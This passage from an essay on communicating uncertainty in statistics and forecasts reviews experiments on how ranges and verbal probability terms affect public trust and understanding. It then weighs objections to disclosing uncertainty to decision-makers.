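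The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are politically disputed in Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from other people. In the fifth, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range considered the figure slightly more uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

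These results are more reassuring about trust than about understanding. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was. The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8 to 3.9 percent, with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent for the new figure. Because that range includes 3.8 percent, a careful reader would have doubted whether unemployment had risen at all, but the experiment did not test whether readers noticed this.

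The numbers in these experiments also described the past or present, whereas models often predict the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this limitation in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of COVID-19 patients in their seventies who needed hospital care, which was 17 percent with a range of 10 to 34 percent. Showing the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the source.

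They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of COVID-19 deaths per day or a projection for the next week. The projection was 591, and some participants also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust, but people who saw it considered the projection no more uncertain than did those who saw only 591. Perhaps participants already assumed that a forecast would be rough. They may also have overlooked the range, even though its upper limit was almost three times its lower limit. If so, trust did not fall significantly partly because they had not noticed the uncertainty.

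### Newer evidence on trust

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 found no clear effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major methodological problems. Most of the experiments used invented situations with no real communicator, so they cannot show what happens when people already like or distrust the official speaking.

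How much users trust a model may depend on the kind of uncertainty they are told about. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined results from 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting disagreement among experts was associated with a fall of 0.12. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a modeller who shows the results of several conflicting models may lose a little more trust than one who puts a range around a single model's result, even though showing the conflicting results is often more honest.

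*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) is one exception to the general picture. It reports a pair of trials, in Norway and the United States, in which researchers told people about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less. The fall among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

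Most of the experiments do not support, as a general rule, Saltelli's claim that being open about uncertainty strengthens public trust. Kerr and colleagues found no case in which stating uncertainty increased trust. Openness may help later, if the findings change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read that a health authority had found no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had mentioned the uncertainty at the start. Modellers often revise their forecasts, so limiting this later loss of trust is probably a better reason for candour than any immediate gain.

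### How people read "likely"

Modellers who want to avoid false precision often express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives these words fixed meanings. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" means 90 to 100 percent. Other bodies define the words differently. In NATO's scale, for example, "likely" means 60 to 90 percent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

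David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and state the probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers had the panel's table defining terms such as "very likely", and others saw the numbers inside the sentences. A later version of the study covered 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and printing the numbers next to the words reduced the gap.

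The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reviewed this research. Giving readers the table improved their interpretations only slightly. The meanings people gave to different terms overlapped a great deal, and some readers reversed the order of the terms.

Such misreadings can change a decision. If a panel means 95 percent by "very likely" and a reader understands 70 percent, the reader will think the opposite outcome has a 30 percent chance, six times the 5 percent the panel meant.

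Experts also disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland what probability they meant when they called an avalanche "likely". Ten gave 50 percent or less, including one who gave 8 percent. These low figures may be reasonable, since a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone about to cross the slope. But a skier who knows only the everyday meaning of "likely" can't tell which meaning the forecaster intended.

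Modellers can avoid most of the confusion by putting the probability range next to the term, as in "very likely (90 to 100 percent)". When they cannot give a probability, as with many scenarios, they should say so instead of using a word that implies one.

### Objections to disclosure

A wide range could have prompted action at Grand Forks, contrary to the objection that a decision-maker who sees one will do nothing. Suppose that raising the levees from 52 to 55 feet would have cost $10 million, and that a flood over the top would have cost $1 billion. A mayor who took the forecast of 49 feet as certain would have seen no reason to build higher. With a standard deviation of 4 feet, the extra height would have lowered the chance of a flood from 23 to 7 percent, saving $160 million on average. A mayor who knew this would have had a strong reason to raise the levees, provided there was time.

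Experiments with weather maps support the same conclusion. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) cites a study in which people made better decisions about precautions when the forecast included a range. In the trials about glasses, however, people who learned how uncertain the benefit was became less willing to wear them. That response is reasonable if the evidence for a measure is weak, though someone who wants as many people as possible to wear glasses will see it as a drawback of disclosing the uncertainty.

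Another objection is that admitting uncertainty helps people who want to spread doubt. Opponents of regulation have exploited uncertainty in the debates about tobacco and climate change. In Dries, McDowell and colleagues' *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), 600 Americans read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not, and some versions mentioned uncertainty. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, dealt with extreme weather. Mentioning uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among people who did not. It did not push the two sides further apart in their trust or beliefs.

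Those experiments tested single messages, not organised campaigns that repeat one caveat for years. Confident claims may also have an advantage online. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that science messages spread less when they express uncertainty. But hiding uncertainty gives doubters a better argument once they discover it was hidden. A numerical range also limits what doubters can claim. If a modeller estimates that a policy will prevent between 2,000 and 9,000 deaths, they can argue for the lower number, but they cannot cite the range as evidence that the policy does nothing.

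A politician may also pick whichever end of the range suits a policy. Modellers can make this harder by stating how likely the extremes are. In the 28-day forecast, only one run in 40 gives more than 8.4 million infections. A minister who quotes 8.4 million without the "one in 40" then misrepresents the advice, and journalists can point this out. For scenarios without probabilities, such as the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, modellers can only state the conditions each one assumes and present other scenarios beside the worst one.

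The hardest objection is that the most truthful answer may not be the most useful. A hospital manager who asks how many beds to prepare can do little with two probability distributions, a list of omissions and a table of pedigree scores.

Modellers can shorten such an answer without making it falsely certain. In the earlier example of two models that disagreed about intensive care beds, the manager does not need the details of either model. Modellers could say that one points to about 40 beds and the other to about 80, and that the evidence so far does not favour either. The manager can then decide whether to pay for beds that may stand empty or risk a shortage, and should be the one to decide because they are responsible for the choice.
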